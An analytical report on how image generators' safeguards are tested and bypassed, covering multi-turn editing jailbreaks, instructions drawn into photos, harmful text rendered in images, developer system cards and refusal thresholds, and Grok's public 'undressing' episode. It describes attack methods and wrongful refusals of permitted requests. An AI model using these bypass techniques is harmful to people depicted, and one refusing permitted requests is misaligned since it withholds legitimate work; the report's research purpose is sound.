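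White Circle has offered two possible explanations, according to *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put new capabilities ahead of safeguards. Neither explanation has been tested. The first fits OpenAI's statement that the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 are built on the same foundations as those for version 2.0, with some additions. If it is right, a generator that better understands a roundabout request would produce more of what the attacker wants, even behind equally good filters. OpenAI could test this by running the old and new generators behind identical filters with the same prompts. Outsiders can't run that test because they only have access to the complete service.

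The OpenAI comparison also omits GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the company lists under Images 2.5. It is too early to conclude that image safeguards in general are getting weaker.

Watson, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions about the results. Infobae, also citing Ars Technica, reports that White Circle shared its findings with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. The company plans to present the study at the NeurIPS conference in November and to release the attack code so that developers can reproduce the tests. Those who repeat the attack may not be testing the same filters.

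### Filters that change during a test

Outside testing can prompt a company to change its service. In May 2026, the British security firm Mindgard told OpenAI about a harmless-looking prompt that made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says that OpenAI first sent an automated reply and that users could easily bypass its attempted fix. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard then found that further small changes to the prompt still worked. A test of the original prompt might have shown the safeguard failing in May and working in June, although the underlying weakness remained.

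Changes can also affect legitimate users. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie trade complains that the model suddenly began rejecting ordinary product pictures after months of normal use. One complaint is weak evidence of a general change, but it illustrates a problem with testing only prohibited requests. A tighter filter can lower the attack success rate by blocking more requests of every kind, and such a test would record this as an improvement.

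Testers can partly guard against changes to a service during a study by sending the same small set of prohibited and harmless prompts at the start, middle and end, and treating any shift in the results as a sign that the service has changed. They can also publish the dates and raw counts alongside the percentages, including how many requests the service refused. These precautions would not reveal which filter had changed, but they would make it easier to tell a better attack from a weaker safeguard. Kharlapenko has warned, according to Infobae, that the field has no agreed minimum standards for such tests.

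## Tests of chatbots that edit photographs over several turns

In most of the tests described so far, researchers sent a service one written prompt and judged the picture it returned. A chatbot can also use earlier messages, accept photographs and, now, put whole paragraphs of readable text into a picture. Its safeguards therefore have to check the conversation, the uploads and the text in the output together, and researchers have bypassed them through each of these.

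### Four harmless requests, one forbidden picture

A hypothetical image service is forbidden only from drawing snowmen. Its prompt filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A user asks for a large white ball on a lawn, then a smaller ball on top of it, then a carrot in the middle of the upper ball, then a hat. None of the four messages scores more than 0.1, so the filter allows them all and the service draws a snowman.

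A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because a filter that checks only the current message must give "add a hat" the same score whether the earlier messages described white balls or a birthday party. It has to allow both or block both. Adding up the scores doesn't work either, because the snowman totals 0.4 at most, while ten innocent edits at 0.1 each total 1.0.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, tested this approach on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. They collected 150 requests that all four models refused, then split them into 1,070 sequences of smaller edits. Three people judged the results by majority vote. The share of sequences that produced a harmful picture ranged from 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.3% on GPT-4o. In a sample of 50 requests, the success rate per request was 60% to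 86%, presumably higher because each request had about seven sequences and only one had to succeed. If the sequences had succeeded independently, GPT-4o's rate per request would have been close to 100%, so most ways of splitting some requests evidently failed.

These figures are more trustworthy than most because they come from human judges, but the definition of harm was loose. About four-fifths of the sequences asked for written slogans rather than scenes, and one of the paper's examples is an accusation that ChatGPT is criminal. A chatbot may refuse to draw that, but few published rules forbid it, so some of the successes may not be jailbreaks as the term is used in this report.

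The study also exaggerates how much the extra turns matter, because it kept only requests that had failed as a single prompt. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by keeping the harmful target the same and changing only how the request was presented. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 26.4% of cases with one prompt and 31.3% with four turns of editing. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 44.0% and 53.9%. Spreading a request over several turns therefore raised the rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, far less than the 2024 study might suggest. Three models judged the pictures, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human raters.

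Some open-weight models became safer over several turns. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% to 17.4%, probably because it lost track of the edits. Multi-turn attacks require a model that follows conversations well, so chatbots may become more vulnerable to them as they improve.

### Why reading the whole conversation is not enough

An obvious remedy is to have the filter check everything the user has said. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested this remedy with an attack called Inception, which splits a prohibited prompt along its grammatical structure and sends the pieces one at a time. If the system blocks a piece, Inception rewrites it at greater length and splits it again.

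Developer interfaces for image generators usually handle each request with no memory of earlier messages, so the researchers built their own chat system around Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used OpenAI's moderation models to filter prompts and outputs. On one set of 100 prompts, Inception had a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 12.3% for SneakyPrompt. When the researchers sent the resulting prompts to commercial chatbots, the success rates were 48.0% on ChatGPT, 52.3% on Gemini and 56.7% on xAI's Grok.

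The image filter provided most of the protection in the simulated system. On a second set of 30 prompts, Inception succeeded 47.3% of the time against OpenAI's text filter alone, 30.7% against its image filter alone and 28.7% against both. This fits the snowman example, where the content was split across messages but appeared together in the finished picture.

The researchers then added a "memory scanner", which runs the moderation model on the accumulated conversation before the system generates an image. The attack's success rate fell from 32.3% to 27.7% on the larger set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the smaller one, or by about five prompts in 100 and two in 30. Zhao and colleagues think the pieces, even when read together, no longer express the prohibited idea in words, and that it appears only when the image generator combines these harmless details into a scene.

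Another defence had a model write a caption for the finished picture and passed the caption to a text filter. This did worse than the ordinary image filter when used in its place (41.7% of attacks succeeded on the larger set) and slightly better when the two were used together (26.7%). A check for disjointed text was useless because honest users also refine their pictures in fragments.

Wang and colleagues had much better results by questioning the chatbot itself. They took 40 sequences that had worked on all four chatbots and added an instruction telling the chatbot to describe the picture it was about to make and decide whether it was safe. This stopped 97% of them on average. Asking only for the safety decision stopped 94%, so the description added little, and asking only for the description stopped 26%. The chatbots could apparently recognise most of these requests as harmful but didn't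 do so unprompted.

That result may not hold against Inception, a more thorough attack, or against anyone who adapts to the new instruction. The test also contained no harmless conversations, so it can't show how many ordinary edits the extra question would block. The known drawback is delay, because the chatbot has to write a description before it draws.

Inception's high success rates on commercial chatbots need more checking. GPT-4o judged the pictures, and the researchers validated it only on images that all three human raters had labelled the same way. It produced no false positives on those images, but the researchers had excluded the disputed ones, where a judge too ready to count attacks as successful would distort the rates most. SneakyPrompt's result is another reason for caution. It scored 18.7% on ChatGPT in this study, which lists the generator as DALL-E 3, whereas Kharlapenko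 and colleagues got 0% with SneakyPrompt on DALL-E 3. The prompts, the version of the service or the judge could explain the gap.

### Instructions drawn on a photograph

Photo editing creates a different problem because the upload and the instruction can each be harmful. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how sensitive commercial editors are to each. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions, some neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), some meant to hide sensitive content and some openly harmful.

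Google's editor blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's blocked 81.6%. Whether the picture was safe made almost no difference, as Google's editor allowed 13.1% of harmful instructions with safe pictures and 12.7% with unsafe ones. When an unsafe picture came with a neutral instruction, Google's editor blocked only 24.2% of requests and OpenAI's blocked 22.4%. OpenAI's editor also seemed to be reacting to particular words, since it refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed a third of the requests with another that a moderation model had scored as equally risky.

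These numbers measure whether the service agreed to an edit, and an edit it agreed to may be harmless. A newspaper, for example, might have good reason to brighten a war photograph. Both image editors failed more clearly when they blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or anonymise unsafe pictures, because those edits would have made the pictures less harmful.

If safeguards depend mainly on the written message, an attacker can leave the message empty and put the instruction in the picture. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 1,054 images that marked a region and used arrows, symbols or writing to show how to edit it. Of these, 80.9% got past the safeguards of Nano Banana Pro and 70.3% got past those of GPT Image 1.5. These widely quoted rates include requests that the editor misread, producing a meaningless picture. Valid edits that the judge rated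 highly harmful made up 70.6% for Nano Banana Pro and 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5.

The researchers also sent the instructions for a fifth of the collection as ordinary text. The table compares results for the two formats under both ways of counting.

| Editor | Got past safeguards: text | Got past safeguards: image | Valid and highly harmful: text | Valid and highly harmful: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
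| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

Moving the instruction from the text into the picture helped attacks on the two better-defended editors, although the gain for GPT Image 1.5 drops from 24.9 points to 12.1 under the stricter count. It did not help against the other two, which allowed most harmful text instructions anyway and sometimes failed to understand the drawings.

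Human reviewers would probably find fairly similar rates of valid and highly harmful edits. In a 5% sample of the pictures, people rated 75.1% as valid and highly harmful, and the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated 75.0% that way. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, however. The sample also mixed pictures from seven editors, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate for each.

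Hou and colleagues also tested a defence on the open-weight version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which has no safeguards against such requests. Before the editor draws anything, its built-in vision-language model predicts from the picture and text whether the result will be safe. With this check, the share of attacks that got through fell from 100% to 66.9%. The check adds little computing time because the model has already processed the picture. It was less effective against fabricated or misleading content, which takes knowledge of the world to recognise.

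In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, the defence caught 75% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 33% it stopped in the main test. Without written reasoning, it caught only about half. Given one harmful and one harmless request at random, the defence would rate the harmful one as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, a developer who set it to stop most attacks would also block many legitimate edits.

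An attacker can also split an instruction between the text and the picture, so that neither is complete alone. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) reports that current editing models can combine the two parts and carry out the harmful edit. As a defence, it proposes reconstructing the whole edit before deciding whether to allow it, but based on tests with harmless edits, it also calls for a better balance between safety and usefulness.

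### Harmful text in the finished picture

Older image generators often misspelled or garbled text, so there was little reason to worry about what it said. Current ones can produce a legible poster or a page from a manual, and a chatbot that refuses to write something may still produce it as text in an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) described attacks of this kind a few months before *TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) called the weakness previously unreported. Most of the 2024 editing sequences were also meant to produce written slogans.

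Xie and colleagues began by sending each of 400 harmful requests to a Gemini image model twice, once asking for text and once for a picture. The model complied with the picture requests more often, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. That gap probably overstates the difference, because the picture prompt asked for an image containing only the words of the request. The model could comply by printing a harmful question without answering it.

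The attack program Typo searches for combinations of a pretext and a visual layout that make the generator write detailed harmful instructions into a picture. GPT-5 scored each result from 0 to 5 for severity and usefulness to a wrongdoer, and a score of 4 counted as success. Typo succeeded with 91% to 97% of requests on GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, usually within three attempts. Unaltered requests succeeded 0% to 34% of the time. AutoDAN-Turbo, an older program designed to attack chatbots, reached 73% to 90%, so the weakness doesn't depend on Typo's particular tricks. Inception reached 19% to 34%, but it was designed to produce prohibited scenes rather than written instructions, so this is a poor test of its original claims.

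Typo stops searching as soon as GPT-5 gives a high enough score, so some of its successes may only exploit GPT-5's mistakes. The researchers report that manual review agreed with GPT-5 more than 95% of the time. If that also holds for the pictures counted as successes, stricter reviewers would lower the success rates by only a few points. But GPT-5 rated how usable the instructions looked, and convincing instructions can be wrong. Experts in each subject would need to check whether these pictures would help someone do harm.

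Ordinary filters did little against Typo on GPT-Image-2. Typo got past a word list 95% of the time and a check for gibberish 96% of the time. One image classifier missed 95% of the attacks, and another missed 78% while wrongly flagging 7% of harmless samples. The best defence used software to read the writing in the picture, then passed the text to a classifier. It let through only 9% of attacks with a plain layout, but up to 81% of those with layouts that people can read and the software can't.

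A filter that is better at reading pictures should close much of that gap. In the experiment, an attack counted as a success only if GPT-5 recognised the picture as harmful, so a service could use a similar model as its output filter. GPT-5 had the advantage of seeing the original harmful request, though, which an attacker would hide from the service. Running a large model on every picture would also cost money, and attackers would search for layouts that it misreads. A fair test would show the model only the finished picture, mix in ordinary posters and safety manuals, and count both the attacks it missed and the harmless pictures it blocked.

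## What developers report about their own safeguards

A company that runs an image generator can test it in ways outsiders cannot, by switching off one safeguard at a time, looking at the pictures its filters withheld and taking test prompts from real use. OpenAI publishes some of these results in system cards, documents released with a model that describe its risks, safeguards and tests. But OpenAI also writes the rules, chooses the prompts and builds the judge, and it has a product to sell. The cards compare its image models only with its own earlier ones, so they can't show whether its generator is safer than those of Google, xAI or Black Forest Labs.

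### Layers from GPT-4o to Images 2.6

In March 2025, OpenAI described three successive checks for GPT-4o's image generator. First, the chat model could decline to start the generator. Classifiers could then block the prompt or an uploaded picture. Finally, a classifier for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" examined the finished picture. Users whom OpenAI believed to be under 18 faced tighter limits.

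The later cards keep this outline but strengthen parts of it. In Images 2.0 (April 2026), the reasoning monitor checked the inputs as well as the finished picture. In Images 2.5 (September 2026), language models checked each request against the rules before it reached the generator, and OpenAI added a combined check of uploaded pictures and prompts to catch malicious edits. This addresses the weakness that Yang, Wu and colleagues found in commercial photo editors, which judged the instruction with little regard for the picture. The card gives no separate failure rate for edits, so readers can't tell from it how much the new check helps.

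OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning monitors, which are models that receive a written policy along with the content to classify and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the written policy. With a reasoning monitor, a developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model, but classification takes longer. OpenAI first developed this approach for internal use.

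Better text rendering created another risk. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert found a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied a biological-safety policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor on 772 images but published only that its precision and recall were "comparable" to those of its text systems. For Images 2.5, the company had the models write their reasoning and answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI kept the biological precautions anyway.

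Images 2.6 followed on November 4, 2026, and CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that it can also make short animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists a system card for it covering safety evaluations and safeguards. With animation, the output filter also has to check sequences of frames, because frames that are harmless separately can form a prohibited sequence, much as harmless messages together produced a forbidden image of a snowman.

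### The price of a refusal

The GPT-4o addendum shows how the chat model's refusals affect honest users. OpenAI used the red-teamers' prompts and two other sets of prompts, and an automated judge graded all the results.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | Unsafe output: with refusals | Permitted requests refused: filters only | Permitted requests refused: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
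| Written by red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Refusals blocked many permitted requests in the first two sets, probably because those prompts were meant to test borderline cases, where permitted and prohibited requests look alike. On the real-world prompts, refusals changed little in either direction.

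Surprisingly, the real-world prompts had the highest unsafe rate. OpenAI drew them from several safety categories but didn't publish how many prompts there were or what share asked for prohibited content. The 6.8% therefore can't be read as the share of everyday requests that produce a violating image.

The rise in wrongful refusals also depended on the subject. For violent, abusive or hateful images, refusals cut the unsafe rate on the red-teamers' prompts from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic images, the unsafe rate fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. Violence is harder to judge from a request because OpenAI allows it in many artistic and fictional settings. Some of the smaller categories have too few prompts to be informative. OpenAI reports a safe rate of 99.9% on 25 prompts about illicit activities, which is impossible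 because a single failure would lower the rate to 96%.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often requests were wrongly refused. A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score on the overall measures in both.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a service receives 1 million requests, 5,000 of which break the rules, and its developer can choose between two thresholds for blocking requests.

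| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Permitted requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Prohibited requests missed | 50 | 5 |
| Permitted requests wrongly blocked | 9,950 | 49,750 |
| Share of blocked requests that were prohibited | 33% | 9% |

The stricter threshold stops 45 more prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 39,800 more permitted ones. It is worth choosing only if

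harm of one miss / harm of one wrongful block > 39,800 / 45 ≈ 884

The filter is justified only if letting one prohibited request through is at least 884 times as bad as turning away one honest user. Most people would accept that trade-off to stop sexual images of children, but few would accept it to stop a gory film poster. A sensible developer therefore sets a different threshold for each kind of content.

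At GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic pictures of minors, so it used a classifier to sort uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and pictures with no realistic person. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases "child". In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic children, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed one, which means about 270 false alarms. It also mislabelled 22.4% of the realistic adults, presumably often as children. More than a quarter of the test images showed realistic children. If the share among real uploads is smaller, a larger proportion of the "child" labels will be wrong.

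### Moving the line on purpose

OpenAI loosened several rules when it launched GPT-4o's image generator. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. She wrote that, without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. The new rules also allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings, as long as the picture didn't clearly endorse an extremist agenda.

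Jang argued that developers notice the harm a picture might do more readily than the value lost when a model refuses to draw it. She expected some people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and thought this would be unfair to the team's work. Her argument is a good reason to count the value lost to refusals, but where to draw the line depends on how often the model wrongly refuses or wrongly allows a request, and how much harm each error does. Her argument also makes it harder to defend leaving a wrongful-refusal rate out of the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

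OpenAI relaxed some restrictions, but it also added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style and kept stricter rules for minors.

OpenAI's free moderation model returns a score for each category as well as a yes-or-no verdict, so programmers can set their own thresholds. When Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked FLUX.2 behind an OpenAI moderation classifier, a stricter threshold stopped nearly all the violating images.

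Programmers have little published evidence for choosing a threshold for images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text. These figures are precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is a perfect score, and they range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The model checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its categories for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors apply only to text.

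Services also differ in how much they block. In the 2024 audit by Riccio and colleagues, five models blocked 24.17% of 805 attempts. Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts, and DALL-E 3, used through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, blocked the most. Most blocks came before the service made a picture. Only one of the five prompts about physical appearance got through on every model, and it was about a person whose appearance did not conform to gender norms.

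Some of these blocks were correct under the published rules. Of the 161 prompts, 43 concerned artistic expression, including artistic nudity, and two of the providers banned even non-explicit nudity. The audit doesn't show whether a block was deliberate or a classifier's mistake. A company may have decided that pictures of obese people invite mockery, or its filter may have confused bare skin with sexual content. Riccio and colleagues suggest that American moral traditions influence what these services block. That is plausible for nudity, but they tested only companies they describe as American, so they had no foreign service for comparison.

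### Two failure rates for one model

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give different failure rates for Images 2.0. In April, the company reported 27 failures in 3,112 pictures, or 0.9%. In September, it used Images 2.0 as a baseline for Images 2.5 and reported a rate of 1.64%. The September card doesn't give the number of prompts, but its overall percentages are consistent with 3,112 again, which would mean 51 failures for Images 2.0.

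If these were the same prompts, a rise from 27 to 51 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. OpenAI may have used a different judge or applied its rules differently, but it gives no reason in the card. In both cards, it mentions a shift from checking whether a picture matches a forbidden category to assessing the harm the picture could do. This changes what counts as a failure, so the 2026 rates aren't comparable with those for GPT-4o either.

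In the September test, the new models mostly did as well as the old one or better. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a violating image the safeguards would have let through. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in Images 2.5.

| Subject | Images 2.0 | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
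| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |

OpenAI acknowledges that none of these differences is statistically significant. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, with four, two and one failures. The extremism percentages are consistent with 39 prompts, with one failure for Images 2.0 and none for the others. A model that fails on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 39.

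The significance test also suggests that the two models failed mostly on different prompts. It counts only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. With 3,112 prompts, Sunburst would have failed on 34 and Images 2.0 on 51. This difference could fall short of significance only if both models failed on the same prompt no more than about ten times. Most of Sunburst's failures would then have come from prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely, so blocking the old model's known failures would have done little to prevent the new model's.

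In OpenAI's test, Flare's rate for sexual content was half that of GPT-Image-2, the previous model. The RISE attack, however, produced nudity on Flare more than twice as often as on GPT-Image-2. Both results can be right, because a model can improve on OpenAI's fixed list of prompts while becoming easier for a persistent attacker to exploit.

A filter's catch rate can also be misleading. In the April test, the safeguards missed a larger share of violating pictures in the "thinking" mode than in the standard mode, yet 99.2% of outcomes in the thinking mode were safe, compared with 99.1% in the standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn a prohibited request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The remaining violations may have been harder for the filters to recognise. Outsiders see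 only the final picture or a refusal, so they could not have measured how many pictures broke the rules before filtering.

### Images that outsiders cannot test

Independent checks are hardest for child sexual abuse material, because possessing the test images is illegal. Companies find known images by hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with a database. A newly generated image is not in the database, so a classifier has to recognise it from its content. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using both hash matching and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn.

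On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier developed with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting line for child sexual abuse material. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI found that the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than its existing system while catching roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also says that a flagged image is now about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, because if 52% as many flags catch the same number of abusive images, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct.

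In a test on images from real use, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If the comparison with the existing system used similar images, about 37% of that system's alerts would have been correct. Fewer false alerts should spare reviewers much distressing and unnecessary work.

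None of these figures gives the classifier's recall, which is the share of abusive images it catches. Two classifiers with the same miss rate find the same number of abusive images, whether that rate is 5% or 40%. Measuring recall requires a set of images in which people have already identified every abusive one, including those that no classifier flagged.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes a market with fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse imagery, few buyers and high switching costs, which leaves sellers little incentive to publish rigorous tests. It suggests that sellers report accuracy separately for photographs and AI-generated images. The second figure is the relevant one for an image generator's output filter, since an overall rate based mostly on photographs could hide poor results on generated images. An organisation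 legally authorised to hold such material could test competing classifiers on the same hidden collection and publish both figures without releasing any images.

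## What users were observed to ask for

Tests of safeguards measure what happens when someone tries to defeat them, but not how often users need to. In the best-documented cases of misuse, people got the picture they wanted by asking for it directly.

### Plain requests to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into the social network X. Users can tag it beneath a post, and it replies in public, if asked with an edited version of the picture in the post. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to show women in bikinis or underwear. Because the replies were public, outsiders could count them, which they cannot do with a private chatbot.

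*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users. Bouchaud collected both sets from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering by subject. A language model classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for images, but later accounts, including AI Forensics' own policy brief, describe all 50,000 that way.

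A Google model then classified the images. It found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of all the images and 55% of those that showed anyone. Women appeared to make up 81% of the people in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar shares, though a sample that small could be off by about ten percentage points. About 2% of the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

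AI Forensics points out in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that users did not need to circumvent anything, because Grok complied with simple requests. The requests therefore weren't jailbreaks in the sense used in this report, and some of the resulting images may not have broken xAI's rules. Those rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, according to Gold's CNN article *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. A picture of an adult woman in a bikini could fall outside both bans and still humiliate her.

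Observers can't tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented. Gold cites the AI-detection company Copyleaks, which found that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who asked for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as marketing. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, noticed that such creators seemed to account for a sizeable part of the visible feed.

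Bouchaud's figures limit how much self-promotion can explain. Of the posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to another person's post. In the remaining posts, about 7% of the total, users tagged Grok in a post of their own or in a reply to themselves. If a quarter of all the posts asked for images, this 7% could account for at most 28% of the image requests. Self-promotion could explain most of the sexualised pictures only if nearly everyone who tagged Grok in their own posts or in replies to themselves was asking for one.

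The targets were similar in a smaller sample of 1,625 abusive requests to Grok, which the Centre for Information Resilience examined for *Grok’d*. Women were the subject of 72% of the requests, and 98% of those were sexualised. Since the sample contained only abusive requests, it can't show how common abuse was among all requests.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The most widely quoted figure, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), it took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*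 shows in a table. CCDH then scaled the result up:

4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.00 million

The published estimate of 3,002,712 implies a total closer to 4.62 million than 4.6 million. The estimate averages about 190 images a minute over the period, the same rate that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives.

With a random sample this large, chance would move the estimate by only about 31,000 either way. Classification errors matter much more. If one in ten of the images classed as sexualised was not, and the method missed no sexualised images, the estimate would fall by 300,000.

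CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children, which corresponds to about 100 images in its sample. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture could widen it. Bouchaud's 30 images out of 20,000 would scale up to only about 7,000, but the two studies covered different days and used different definitions, and Bouchaud picked out the 30 by hand.

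The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. It used one AI model to find images containing women among 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to decide whether those images were sexual. CCDH's share was 65%, but it also counted men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, about 43% of the images (0.53 × 0.81) showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the Times's figure. "Minimal attire" and "sexual" are different tests, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it makes a gross error in any of the three estimates less likely.

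### Editing tools without filters

Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models, also hosts "Spaces", web pages where anyone can run a model for free. Its rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) looked for safeguards that would enforce this rule.

They first used a language model to read the code of up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. Among the Spaces that produced images or video, 3% had an output filter, and none checked the user's prompt or upload. Most of the Spaces with a filter used Stable Diffusion's, which Rando and colleagues had reverse-engineered.

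This review could have missed safeguards inside the models, so Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Nine models are too few for a precise rate (95% confidence interval: 40% to 97%), but the result shows that someone with no technical skill could easily find a tool that worked.

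For the third test, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what users submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, these decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model, whose labels the researchers checked on a subset, classed 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, which is about 61% of all submissions. Of the people targeted this way, 95% were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Some of the people in the uploads may have been AI-generated.

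Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces advertised as sexual, but not for image editors in general. Some users probably reworded a request after the error message and sent it again, and removing exact duplicates would not remove the reworded versions. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests. People whom ChatGPT or Gemini has refused also have more reason than others to try an unknown free editor.

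The host could do more to find such tools. In an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics describes a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can produce these images. The prototype found some that could.

### What the people who make them say

Public posts and decoys show what users asked for but not why. The best source on their reasons is a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. RMIT University in Australia led the research with support from Google, and one co-author works at Google, according to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2% of respondents said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes.

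Jawa Pos' *Riset Ungkap 3,2 Persen Orang Dewasa Pernah Menyalahgunakan AI untuk Konten Seksual* reports that 31.1% of those who had made such images said they were experimenting with the technology, and 30.1% said they were showing off. Infobae reports that 20% did it for fun or as a joke, citing a study that Google released in July 2026 and that apparently uses the same survey. Joking was a more common motive for sharing images, given by 40.3% of those who had done so.

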